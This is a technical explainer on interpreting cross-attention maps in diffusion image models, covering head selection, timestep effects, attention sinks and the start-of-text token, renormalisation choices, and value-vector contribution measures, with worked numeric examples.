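If some heads are more relevant than others, leaving out the less relevant ones might give a better heatmap. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*. They generated 100 pictures from prompts such as "photo of a monkey", with ten seeds for each of ten animals. For every picture, they averaged the maps from the 30 heads most relevant to "animals" and compared the marked area with an outline from Grounded-SAM, a segmentation system. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), where 1 is a perfect match.

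| Threshold τ | DAAM, all 128 heads | 20 most relevant | 30 most relevant | 40 most relevant | 30 least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7490 | 0.7436 | 0.7698 | 0.7669 | 0.6654 |
| 0.4 | 0.7540 | 0.7001 | 0.7765 | 0.7412 | 0.6172 |
| 0.5 | 0.6261 | 0.5386 | 0.6785 | 0.6315 | 0.4649 |

With 30 heads, the selective heatmap beats DAAM at every threshold, but by only 0.0225 at 0.4, where both methods do best. At that threshold, using 20 or 40 heads gives a worse result than DAAM. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it scored highest on these same 100 pictures, so the advantage might shrink or disappear on new ones. They also tested only animals and only one model, and they call their findings preliminary.

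The difference between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, at 0.16 for a threshold of 0.4. This is better evidence that heads differ in how well they locate an animal. A comparison against 30 heads chosen at random, or against the least relevant heads for another concept, would make the evidence stronger, because the heads ranked lowest for animals may produce blurred maps for every kind of object.

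The experiment also measures only overlap, so the result supports only a claim about location. Park and colleagues would need an intervention, such as the weakening test, to show that the selected heads did more to create the animal.

In one picture generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The DAAM heatmap for "mouse" covered both. When Park and colleagues used only the 30 heads most relevant to animals, the heatmap covered only the rodent, and with the 30 heads most relevant to electronics it covered only the computer mouse.

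DAAM's heatmap correctly highlights both objects, since both are mice, but it hides a difference between the heads' maps that follows the word's two meanings. The separate heatmaps don't establish that the error arose because one group of heads associated "mouse" with an animal and another with a device. Park and colleagues selected the animal heads because their image features match words like "dog" and "cat", so these heads could be expected to highlight a rodent whatever had caused it to appear. Weakening the animal heads for "mouse" with the same seed would show whether the rodent depends on them. Such a dependence is plausible, because adjusting the heads to correct "lavender" did change the picture.

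### How the maps change during generation

DAAM gives every denoising step the same weight, although the early steps decide most of the composition. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, averaged the maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over all layers but kept the 50 steps separate. For 2,600 prompts, they reduced the maps and the finished pictures to outlines and measured how well the two agreed. The agreement rose quickly in the early steps. In one example, the words' maps already had recognisable shapes about ten steps in. (The scores are relative to the final step, so they show how soon the maps settle but not how well they fit in the end.)

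The early maps can help predict whether a picture will succeed. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* reports that attention to "kitten" clearly separated good seeds from bad by *t* = 800, where *t* is a noise scale that normally counts down from 1,000.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, tested how long the prompt keeps its influence. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps on 1,000 captions and found that the output of the cross-attention layers stopped changing much within five to ten steps. That output includes the value vectors, so the result isn't about the attention weights alone. When they replaced the prompt with an empty one after step 10, a picture of an astronaut riding a horse looked the same as before. On a large set of captions, the pictures scored slightly better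 on FID, which measures how closely a collection of generated images resembles real ones. When they left out the prompt during the early steps instead, the picture changed considerably and the scores became much worse.

This is a problem for using DAAM to measure influence. In a 25-step run, 15 of the steps it adds up would come after the prompt had almost stopped affecting the image. The prompt's early influence also suggests another reading of Tang and colleagues' ablation. Late maps come from a picture in which the hat already has a shape, so including them should improve the overlap with its outline. The early steps matter more for a claim about influence, but their maps are less precise.

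The maps still change somewhat after the composition has settled. For the prompt "a cat playing chess", Hu and colleagues found that the map for "cat" was imprecise at first, marked the cat accurately in the middle steps, and then shifted towards details such as its face. *PACA* (2024) describes a similar change for "fork", whose map first covers the fork's general shape and later concentrates on its head. A bright face in a summed heatmap may therefore reflect the late steps, and doesn't mean that the word had less influence on the rest of the cat.

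Heads and layers also change at different times, at least in models that generate video. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) shows two cross-attention heads from the same layer of Wan2.1, one with a pattern that develops during denoising and one with a pattern that stays the same throughout. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) found that, in maps from 15-step runs, the last layers were most active in the first three steps, while the first layers were brightest in the last three. These are visual observations, and they may not hold for image models. If they do, leaving out the late steps would also change which layers dominate the heatmap.

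### Showing the steps separately

An alternative to a single heatmap is to show one for each step. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) built an interface that does this for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It adds up DAAM's maps over heads and layers but keeps the 30 steps separate. Users move a slider through the steps and see the heatmaps below a timeline. The interface covers 60 prompts, from single objects to pairs such as "a red apple on a wooden table", each with the same 16 seeds.

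One curve on the timeline shows how concentrated a word's map is. Xiao and Legrady divide the map by its total, so that its values $p_i$ sum to 1, and calculate the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A map spread evenly over 4,096 positions has an entropy of about 8.3, and one spread evenly over 100 positions has about 4.6. A second curve shows how much the maps change from one step to the next, so it peaks when attention is moving around the picture. For two words A and B, the interface also shows their overlap (the smaller of the two values at each position) and their difference, A − B. In the apple example, the map for "apple" stays on the fruit, while the one for "table" spreads over the surface around it.

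This display shows whether the map for "hat" was already bright in the right place during the early steps or became bright only after the hat had formed, which a single summed heatmap can't show. An early bright area doesn't prove that the word caused the hat, but it is compatible with that claim in a way that a purely late one is not.

The display has some of the same weaknesses as DAAM. Dividing each map by its total discards the absolute size of the weights, so a word that gets hardly any attention can have the same entropy curve as an important one. It also mixes the heads, although Xiao and Legrady suggest selecting them in future work. Their apple and table maps are averages over all 16 seeds, so they don't describe any one picture.

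Xiao and Legrady divide the timeline into four phases, from "early exploration" to "detail refinement". They chose four for consistency and don't claim that the model itself works in four stages. In a pilot with eight people, the median rating for the timeline was at least 4 out of 5, and most participants correctly reported four phases for a picture of a bird. The interface draws the four phases on the screen, so these answers show that participants could read the display but aren't evidence that the phases are real. Xiao and Legrady were concerned that people would take the maps as proof of cause, and their instructions described the panels as summaries derived from attention.

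## Handling start-of-text and padding tokens

The maps for "hat" contain only a small part of the attention, however a method combines them. In Stable Diffusion, most of the attention goes to the start-of-text token, which comes before every prompt and isn't a word. Yi and colleagues averaged the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 over image positions and prompts and found that the start token's share was above 0.9 throughout generation. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a share above 80% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at every denoising step for ordinary prompts. These models use 77 tokens, so if the start token takes 0.9, the other 76 average about 0.0013 each.

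Researchers call the start-of-text token an attention sink because it receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. Anyone making a heatmap has to decide whether to include this token in the calculation, and the choice can change which part of the image looks brightest.

### Why the weights need somewhere to go

The softmax makes the attention weights at each image position sum to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant there. For example, a head that responds mainly to animals can't give every token a weight of zero at a position in the sky above the monkey. It can still add very little to the image there by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a small value vector. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, describe sinks as uninformative tokens that absorb attention when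 no relevant token exists. The start token suits this role because it is in every prompt.

It works rather like a threshold. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of token *j* at position *i* before the softmax, and number the start token 0. The ratio between a word's weight and the start token's weight depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i0}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{i0})$$

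To get at least a tenth of the start token's weight, a word's score can be no more than 2.3 below the start token's score. The start token's weight is 1 minus the combined weight of all the other tokens, so its map is darkest where the other tokens get the most weight.

Ren and colleagues found that the start token's share of attention rises from the first step to the last. They suggest that the model needs little from the text once the main body of the image exists, which fits the earlier result that replacing the prompt with an empty one after step 10 causes almost no visible change. The rise also means that late steps tend to add less to DAAM's sum than early ones, even though the method treats all steps alike. If the start token's share went from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, the weight left for all other tokens would fall from 0.20 to 0.05.

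The start token's share of attention also depends on the prompt. Ren and colleagues found that it was very small when a prompt made Stable Diffusion reproduce a picture from its training data. Most of the attention stayed on a few "trigger" tokens through all the steps. A word's raw weights could then be many times larger than in an ordinary picture, but a heatmap drawn on its own scale would hide the difference.

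### Why a token position is not a word

CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the start token's vector is the same for every prompt, as are its key and value vectors in any one head. The start token can still affect the picture, but the prompt can change only how much weight it gets. Yi and colleagues conclude that it mainly adjusts the weights on the other tokens.

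What a later token carries depends on the word order. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, give the example "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where "cat" receives information from "blue" during encoding. It can also receive information from "yellow" and "bowl", while the vector for "bowl" can't contain anything about the cat. In "a cat that is blue", the colour comes too late to reach "cat", so heatmaps labelled "cat" for these two prompts show attention to different content. (This restriction doesn't apply to T5, which reads in both directions.)

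The tokens after the last word can carry content from the whole prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1, "a blue bird" has 73 end-of-text tokens, mostly padding, after its three words. Ren and colleagues call the end and padding tokens "summary tokens". They found that these tokens receive more attention when a prompt reproduces one specific training image than when it belongs to a group of prompts that share a template. That makes sense if the summary tokens identify the whole prompt, whereas a shared template gives the model particular words to rely on.

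Yi and colleagues tested what the end-of-text tokens contribute. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" (A) and "a brown chair" (B), and combined A's words with B's end-of-text tokens. The pictures were more likely to match B, especially in shape, and in their examples the object came from B. Some information from A's words still came through.

Yi and colleagues divide all tokens into start, words and end-of-text, so they probably swapped the padding as well. In the bird example, that would replace 73 vectors and leave three, so the result doesn't mean that one end-of-text token outweighs one word. The mixed prompt is also a combination that the encoder would never produce. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a prompt can influence the picture without going through the columns labelled with its words, and a heatmap for "bird" omits that influence. In the same model,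 the start token received more than 0.9 of the attention, so all the end-of-text tokens together averaged less than 0.1.

An end-of-text token can also have a map that looks meaningful when the prompt is empty. Shin, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion Models in Robotic Control*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on frames from a simulated running robot. The end-of-text token's map roughly marked the robot even with an empty prompt, so no word could have produced the bright area. The maps for "cheetah" and "run", two words from a written description of the task, were noisy. This is a single example, and it uses existing frames rather than generated pictures.

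### What happens when the start token is dropped

A common repair is to remove the start token's weight and scale up the others so that they sum to 1 again:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}$$

Removing the start token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can reverse which of two image positions has the higher weight for a word. In an invented example, position X gives the start token 0.90 and "cat" 0.04, while position Y gives them 0.98 and 0.015. Rescaling divides the "cat" weight by 0.10 at X and by 0.02 at Y, giving 0.40 and 0.75, so "cat" becomes stronger at Y.

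| | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| "cat", original weight | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| All other tokens | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| "cat", after the repair | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Both weights are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The model multiplied the value vector for "cat" by the original weight. Within a head, that vector is the same at X and Y, so this head added 2.7 times as much from "cat" at X as at Y. The repaired weight measures how much weight "cat" received relative to the other tokens, excluding the start token. It could help show which word fits a position best, but it exaggerates positions where the head took almost nothing from the prompt. The original weights are a better starting point for claims about influence.

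Removing the start-of-text token and renormalizing distributes all of each position's attention among the remaining tokens, so some of them must look strong even in an empty background. If a method also removes the end-of-text tokens, all the attention goes to the words, and the method discards tokens that carry much of the prompt's content.

The result also depends on whether the start token is removed and the remaining weights renormalized before or after averaging the heads. Suppose that at one position, head 1 gives the start token 0.50 and "cat" 0.10, and head 2 gives them 0.99 and 0.009. Renormalizing each head first gives "cat" 0.20 and 0.90, with an average of 0.55. Averaging the heads first and then renormalizing gives 0.0545 / 0.255, or about 0.21. Renormalizing first lets head 2 dominate the heatmap even though it hardly uses the text.

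Attend-and-Excite (Chefer et al.) steers Stable Diffusion during generation so that every object in the prompt gets a high weight somewhere in the picture. It averages the 16 × 16 maps over layers and heads, removes the start token, and applies a second softmax to the remaining weights instead of dividing them by their sum. *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) copies this step.

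A second softmax has a different effect because its inputs are already small weights. Suppose four other tokens remain and share the rest of the weight equally. "Cat" then gets 0.204 at X and 0.202 at Y, so the order stays the same but the contrast almost disappears. The program can't be doing exactly this, because Chefer and colleagues require each object to reach a value of at least 0.8. Even if "cat" had a weight of 1 and only one other token remained, a plain second softmax would give it at most *e* / (*e* + 1), or 0.73. The program presumably enlarges the weights before the second softmax. If it multiplies them by 100, for example, "cat" would get 0.75 at X and 0.50 at Y, still in the original order.

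Other numbers could give a different order, so "we removed the start token" isn't enough for a reader to interpret a heatmap. The description also needs to include the exact formula and whether the method applied it before or after averaging. The choice matters less for a steering method, since the map only has to push the image in a useful direction.

None of these repairs makes a word's map independent of the other tokens. *FairQueue* (2024) identifies two ways tokens interact. The first is through the softmax, which a repair at least addresses. The second is through the partly generated image, because the queries come from image features that all the tokens helped to shape at earlier steps and layers. Removing the start token afterwards can't undo its influence on those features.

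### Removing sinks during generation

Dropping a token from a heatmap doesn't reveal whether the model needed it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this by suppressing sinks inside Stable Diffusion 3, a joint-attention model. They define a token's attention mass in each head, layer and step as the average weight it receives from all *N* positions in the sequence:

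$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

The sinks are the *k* tokens with the highest mass, so they can differ between heads and steps. On average, the strongest sink received 1.9% of the attention in layer 6, about 9.5% in layer 12, and about 5% in layer 18. These shares are far below the start token's share in Stable Diffusion 1, but they are large for a sequence of 4,429 tokens, the length for a 1024 × 1024 image, where an equal share would be 0.02%.

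Wu and Summa suppressed sinks in two ways. On the score path, they added log η to a sink's score, which multiplies its weight by η before the softmax rescales the row. To remove a sink completely, they subtracted 10,000 from its score. On the value path, they left the attention weights unchanged and replaced the sink's value vector with zeros, an average vector, or a mixture of the average and the original.

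The main experiment removed sinks on the score path for 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. Each altered picture was generated with the same seed as the original. CLIP-T uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, HPS-v2 predicts which pictures people would prefer, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical.

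| Sinks removed | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per head, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top 1 per head, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top 5 per head, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

All the average changes in CLIP-T are within 0.002, the margin Wu and Summa had set for treating two results as equivalent. (Another table gives the first and last CLIP-T changes with opposite signs, but they are still within the margin.) The loss in HPS-v2 from removing five sinks is statistically clear but is less than 1% of the score. Removing the top sink also left CLIP-T unchanged on 5,000 ordinary captions. Scores from BLIP2-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, showed no loss specific to sinks either.

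Removing more tokens did lower HPS-v2 scores. In a smaller test with 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the same top sinks in every head of layer 12 and compared the result with masking the same number of random tokens. HPS-v2 fell by 0.005 more with the sinks masked than with random tokens masked when they removed 10 tokens, and by 0.020 more when they removed 50. CLIP-T showed no significant change, but its interval with 50 tokens ran from −0.008 to +0.004. This extends beyond Wu and Summa's margin of 0.002, so the test can't rule out a loss that would matter by their own standard.

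Masking sinks changed the pictures considerably. In the 64-prompt test, masking one sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, about six times the 0.053 for one random token. With five tokens masked, the LPIPS was 0.436 for sinks and 0.104 for random tokens, a ratio of about four. The sample pictures have new layouts, viewpoints and styles, but they still show what the prompt describes.

The comparison with random tokens matches the number of tokens but not the amount of attention removed. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, most were image patches that received hardly any attention. Masking a token that receives a tenth of the attention should change more than masking one that receives almost none. A comparison with random text tokens, or with a group of tokens whose combined attention equals the sink's, would better test whether sinks have a special role.

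The value-path results are weaker evidence than the main results. They come from 32 prompts, and Wu and Summa's reported check for the accompanying score-path tests covers the token at index 0, which was almost never the strongest sink. The value-path tests may therefore have targeted the wrong token, so their flat results add little evidence.

A test on SDXL applies more directly to the heatmaps most people use, because SDXL has separate cross-attention. Removing the top sink from cross-attention in the middle block changed CLIP-T by −0.0003 over 100 prompts (interval −0.0019 to +0.0012), and LPIPS was 0.077. If SDXL resembles Stable Diffusion 1, that sink was usually the start token. The test left the sinks in the other blocks in place, so it doesn't show that the whole network could work without them.

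### Where the sinks are

Wu and Summa report that index 0 was the top sink less than 0.2% of the time. They contrast this with language models, whose sinks are usually at the start token, but the contrast depends on which token is at index 0. They place the sinks at about 4016 to 4231 and describe these as mostly early text positions. A 1024 × 1024 image takes up 4,096 tokens, so that description fits only if the image comes before the text. Index 0 would then be the top-left image patch, and the text would begin at 4096, inside the range where they found the sinks.

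Wu and Summa found that the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were on the text side in 47,999 of 48,000 records. They acknowledge that their definition favours text, since most queries come from the image. They leave it to future work to identify which text tokens the sinks are, so their result doesn't rule out a start token.

Li, Yang and colleagues state the token order for each model they studied. They counted how often each position was the strongest sink across all heads and layers.

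| Model | Position | What is there | Strongest sink in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 (text first) | 0 | first text token | 0.32% of heads |
| | 7 | text | 12.95% |
| | 511 | last text token | 6.05% |
| | 4544 | bottom-left image patch | 3.04% |
| Z-Image (image first) | 0 | top-left image patch | 0.47% |
| | 4096 | first text token | 10.89% |
| | 4109 | text | 11.62% |

The first text token is therefore a common sink in Z-Image but not in FLUX.1. Position 511 in FLUX.1 is almost certainly padding for any short prompt, but position 7 may hold a word. This is a problem for heatmaps, since the word could get a high weight partly because of its position. Rephrasing the prompt to move the word would be a simple check. Sinks are harder to predict in longer prompts. The top sink varied widely between prompts for 6.8% of FLUX.1 heads on GenEval, but for 92.2% on DPG-Bench, which has longer and denser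 prompts.

Li, Yang and colleagues also suppressed sinks in the 50 heads where attention was most concentrated. They averaged the percentage changes in four scores, including GenEval's test of whether the picture contains the right objects in the right colours and numbers. Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not this test.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sinks' scores by 10 | −0.19% | −0.36% |
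| Set the sinks' value vectors to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Switch off the whole head | −4.19% | −2.36% |

The small losses in the first row agree with Wu and Summa's main result. The losses in the second row are larger, and Li, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks' value vectors hold something useful. Another explanation is that lowering a token's score shifts its weight to other tokens, whereas zeroing its value vector removes its contribution without replacing it. The third row is weaker evidence about sinks than it seems, since switching off 50 random heads in Z-Image already caused a 1.84% loss.

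A further test on FLUX.1 removed positions 7, 511 and 4544 throughout generation. The GenEval score fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while the DPG-Bench and ImageReward scores rose slightly. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing three other positions, so the drop may not be specific to sinks. But the result suggests that a test of individual objects and colours, such as GenEval, can detect errors that an overall score such as CLIP-T could miss.

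Infinity-2B, the third model in the study, behaves very differently. It builds an image from coarse to fine by predicting tokens, without denoising, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Its first token was the strongest sink in 37.52% of heads. Removing that token from early in generation cut the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, while removing it only from a later scale (s8) onwards left the score at 63.35. The collapse is unsurprising because the token represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, but it shows that a sink can be essential in one model and nearly dispensable in another.

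### What a large share of attention implies

A large share of attention means that many image positions matched a token's key better than the other keys, not that the token holds information from the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1, the start token receives most of the attention but holds no information from the prompt, while the end-of-text tokens together receive a small share and can determine which object appears. An attention sink can also hold prompt information. In Qwen-Image, the five formatting tokens that receive 19% of the image's attention also pick up the object's identity.

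A token's large share of attention doesn't show that the model needs it to follow the prompt. Removing the top sink (the token that receives the most attention) from one layer of Stable Diffusion 3 changed the pictures but left their match to the prompt almost unchanged. Attention mass can therefore affect which picture the model makes even when it has little effect on whether the picture fits the prompt.

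The average weight in the "hat" heatmap is therefore a poor guide to the word's importance, and comparing it with the average for "monkey" won't reliably show which word influenced the image more. Differences between positions within the "hat" map are less affected, as long as the method keeps the original weights. If it renormalises them, a patch may be bright only because the start token took nearly all the attention there.

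## Weighting attention by value vectors and outputs

Two images can share the same cross-attention maps and still show different things. Hertz and colleagues demonstrated this with an editing method that runs the model on two prompts, starting from the same noise. At each step, the method copies the attention weights from the original prompt's run into the new prompt's run, which keeps its own value vectors. When they changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", the image kept its layout and background, but the lemons in the top left became pumpkins. A "pasta cake" also kept the structure, with layers of pasta and tomato sauce.

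Tang and colleagues used the same technique in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to study adjectives. They fixed all the maps to those from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey for "metallic" and wooden for "wooden". The ground was rugged in "a bumpy ball rolling down a hill", but replacing "bumpy" with "smooth" made it flatter, and "spiky" added blades of grass. Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it.

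With the attention weights fixed, the new adjective could change the picture only through the value vectors. A heatmap of the fixed maps would look identical for "rusty", "metallic" and "wooden", so it couldn't explain why the shovel was made of one material rather than another.

The DAAM heatmap for an adjective might still show where the word had an effect. The heatmap for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel, and the background did change. This breadth seems to be common. In heatmaps from 1,000 prompts, the adjective's area covered 77.6% of its noun's area on average, while the noun's area covered only 62.4% of the adjective's.

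However, the experiment doesn't show that the change came through the adjective's own column, because replacing "rusty" also changes the value vectors of later tokens, including "shovel", "shed" and the end-of-text tokens. The shed may have turned wooden because the vector for "shed" now carried information from "wooden". Replacing only the adjective's value vector would distinguish between these explanations. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, although Tang and colleagues point out that one could measure the extra green in the background of a "green car".

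### What the maps control

The fixed maps strongly affect layout. The more steps Hertz and colleagues used the old maps for, the closer the result stayed to the original, whereas reusing the seed alone didn't preserve the cake's structure. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but kept the old maps for every step, the model still drew a bicycle. The weights can therefore affect which object appears as well as where it goes, presumably because a car doesn't fit the old layout.

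Prompt-to-Prompt also lets users strengthen or weaken a word by multiplying its attention weights by a number between −2 and 2, for example to control the amount of snow on a mountain. The multiplication happens after the softmax, so doubling a word's weights has the same effect on the layer's output as doubling its value vector. These edits therefore show that the product of the weights and the value vector matters, but they can't show the effect of the weights separately.

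Liu and colleagues argue that the maps contain information about the object itself. Besides the tests with "car" and "a", they trained classifiers on the maps for the colour or animal word. The prompts covered ten colours and ten animals, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the self-attention weights. The table gives the average accuracy over seven layers for the categories they report.

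| Word in the prompt | From the word's cross-attention map | From self-attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 95% | 55% |
| horse | 93% | 59% |
| sheep | 98% | 44% |
| leopard | 94% | 57% |
| tiger | 97% | 36% |
| green | 77% | 3% |
| white | 90% | 19% |
| orange | 93% | 0% |
| yellow | 82% | 13% |
| red | 76% | 13% |

A classifier could recognise some animals from their outlines in the map. Outlines explain the result less well for colours, since a green car and a red car can have the same shape. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the weights depend on the word's key, so they retain some information about the word. The result shows that the weights contain this information, but not that later layers use it.

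Their editing tests come closer to showing an effect. When they replaced the edited word's map in every layer with the map from the original picture, a dog didn't fully turn into a rabbit and a black car didn't turn coral. But in Tang and colleagues' test, the colour changed with all the maps fixed. The two experiments replaced different sets of maps, and both rely on examples, so they don't establish how often keeping the original maps prevents a colour change.

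A larger comparison suggests that such failures are far from universal. On 756 pairs of car prompts, Hertz and colleagues' method scored 25.96 on a CLIP measure of how well the pictures matched the new prompt. Liu and colleagues' method, which leaves cross-attention alone and copies self-attention weights in layers 4 to 14, scored 26.02. The gap was wider on a measure of whether the picture changed in the same direction as the prompt, with 0.2451 for Hertz and colleagues' method and 0.2659 for Liu and colleagues'.

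### The contribution vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring directly what each token adds to the features. The output projection $W_O$ can be cut into one block per head, which turns the layer's output at image position *i* into a sum with one term for every token in every head:

$$y_i = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} o_i^{(h)} = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^{(h)} f_j^{(h)}, \qquad f_j^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} e_j$$

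Here $f_j^{(h)}$ is the value vector after the output projection. Each term in the sum is a contribution vector, and its length is the attention weight times the length of $f_j^{(h)}$:

$$c_{ij}^{(h)} = A_{ij}^{(h)} f_j^{(h)}, \qquad \|c_{ij}^{(h)}\| = A_{ij}^{(h)}\,\|f_j^{(h)}\|$$

A token with an attention weight of 0.70 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07 to the attention output, while a token with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.30.

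Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the length of $f_j$ had a standard deviation of 22% of its average, enough to reorder tokens with similar weights. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The largest corrections affected tokens that aren't words. BERT's separator token, [SEP], received very high attention weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for the opening token [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the idea that a head can attend to [SEP] when it has nothing to add.

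BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through the length of their vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. If an image model does the same, its attention weights would overstate the contribution of words such as "with" and "a".

The experiment closest to text-to-image cross-attention used a German-to-English translation model, in which positions in the English sentence attend to words in the German one. Kobayashi and colleagues used the attention to guess which words translate each other and checked the guesses against human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths. Averaged over all layers, it fell from 68.5% to 60.4%. All four figures are averages over five training runs.

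The lengths agree better with people, but this doesn't establish that they are more faithful. A layer with large contributions also isn't always the best one to use. The layer with the largest average contributions was the most accurate in the figures above, which match each German word with the English word that the model has just read. When each German word was instead matched with the English word that the model was about to write, the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best layer.

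### How value vectors would change a heatmap

Applying the same correction to DAAM would mean multiplying each map by the length of the word's projected value vector before adding the maps together:

$$D^{\text{norm}}[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \|f^{(l,h)}\|\,\tilde A^{(t,l,h)}[x,y]$$

Within one head of a U-Net, a word's $f$ is the same at every image position and every step, so the correction can't move the bright area in that head's map. It changes only how much each head contributes to the combined heatmap.

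Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors can reverse the result. In the earlier example with 128 heads, one selective head gave "hat" a weight of 0.60 in region A and none in region B, but the plain average made B brighter. Suppose the value vector for "hat" is *m* times as long in the selective head as in the others. The total for A becomes 0.60*m* + 1.27, while the total for B stays at 2.54, so A is brighter when *m* exceeds about 2.1. If *m* is 10, the total for A is 7.27, almost three times the total for B.

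In a joint-attention model, the text vectors change between layers and steps, so the multipliers change too. Within one head at one step, each multiplier is the same for every image position.

Adding lengths also ignores the possibility that two heads push the features in opposite directions. Kobayashi and colleagues handle several heads by adding a token's contribution vectors first and then measuring the length of the sum:

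$$\Big\|\sum_h A_{ij}^{(h)} f_j^{(h)}\Big\|$$

With this version, the bright area can move in ways that a fixed multiplier for each head could not produce, because heads may cancel at one position and reinforce each other at another. Adding raw lengths across layers could also let a few layers dominate, since a contribution of length 0.3 may be large in one layer and trivial in another, depending on the size of the features there. A description of a "value-weighted" heatmap therefore needs to explain how the heads and layers were combined.

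### When contributions cancel

The contributions of different words can also cancel each other at a single position. The table gives an invented example with one position, one head and two feature dimensions. Its value vectors already include the output projection.

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Contribution vector | Length of contribution | Projection on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
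| start | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 0.016 |
| cat | 0.10 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.292 |
| red | 0.10 | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.068 |
| blue | 0.10 | (−3, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 | −0.068 |
| Total | 1.00 | | (0.07, 0.3) | | 0.308 |

The start token has seven times the attention weight of any word, but its contribution is less than a quarter as long. Measuring importance by length therefore corrects for the token's large weight, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP]. But it also makes "red" and "blue" look as important as "cat", although their contributions cancel exactly and the output would still be (0.07, 0.3) without them.

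The last column takes direction into account. It measures how far each contribution points along the output, using the dot product:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} \cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|}$$

The four projections add up to 0.308, the length of the output. "Cat" accounts for most of it, while "red" adds a little and "blue" subtracts the same amount.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use this projection to analyse language models. They divide it by the length of the output once more, so that the shares add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.052 for the start token, 0.948 for "cat", 0.221 for "red" and −0.221 for "blue". The formula combines the attention weight with the relative length of the vector and its direction, where θ is the angle between $f_j$ and the output:

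$$\frac{c_{ij} \cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|f_j\|}{\|y_i\|}\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

The small projections for the colours can also mislead. Removing "red" alone, with the other weights unchanged, would leave an output of (−0.23, 0.3). This changes the output by 0.30, as much as removing "cat" does, and turns it by about 51 degrees. If the first dimension determined the animal's colour, the cat might come out blue. The length of a token's contribution is exactly how much the output changes when only that contribution is removed, whereas the projection is the token's share of the output that the layer actually produced.

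The signs are also sensitive to small changes in the start token. "Red" has a positive projection only because the start token adds a small amount in the same direction. If the start token's value vector were (−0.1, 0), "blue" would have the positive projection and "red" the negative one, with both words' weights and vectors unchanged.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the shares on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens in a text by different measures, set the projected value vectors of some tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. If a measure ranks tokens well, prediction should get much worse without its top-ranked tokens and only slightly worse without its lowest-ranked ones.

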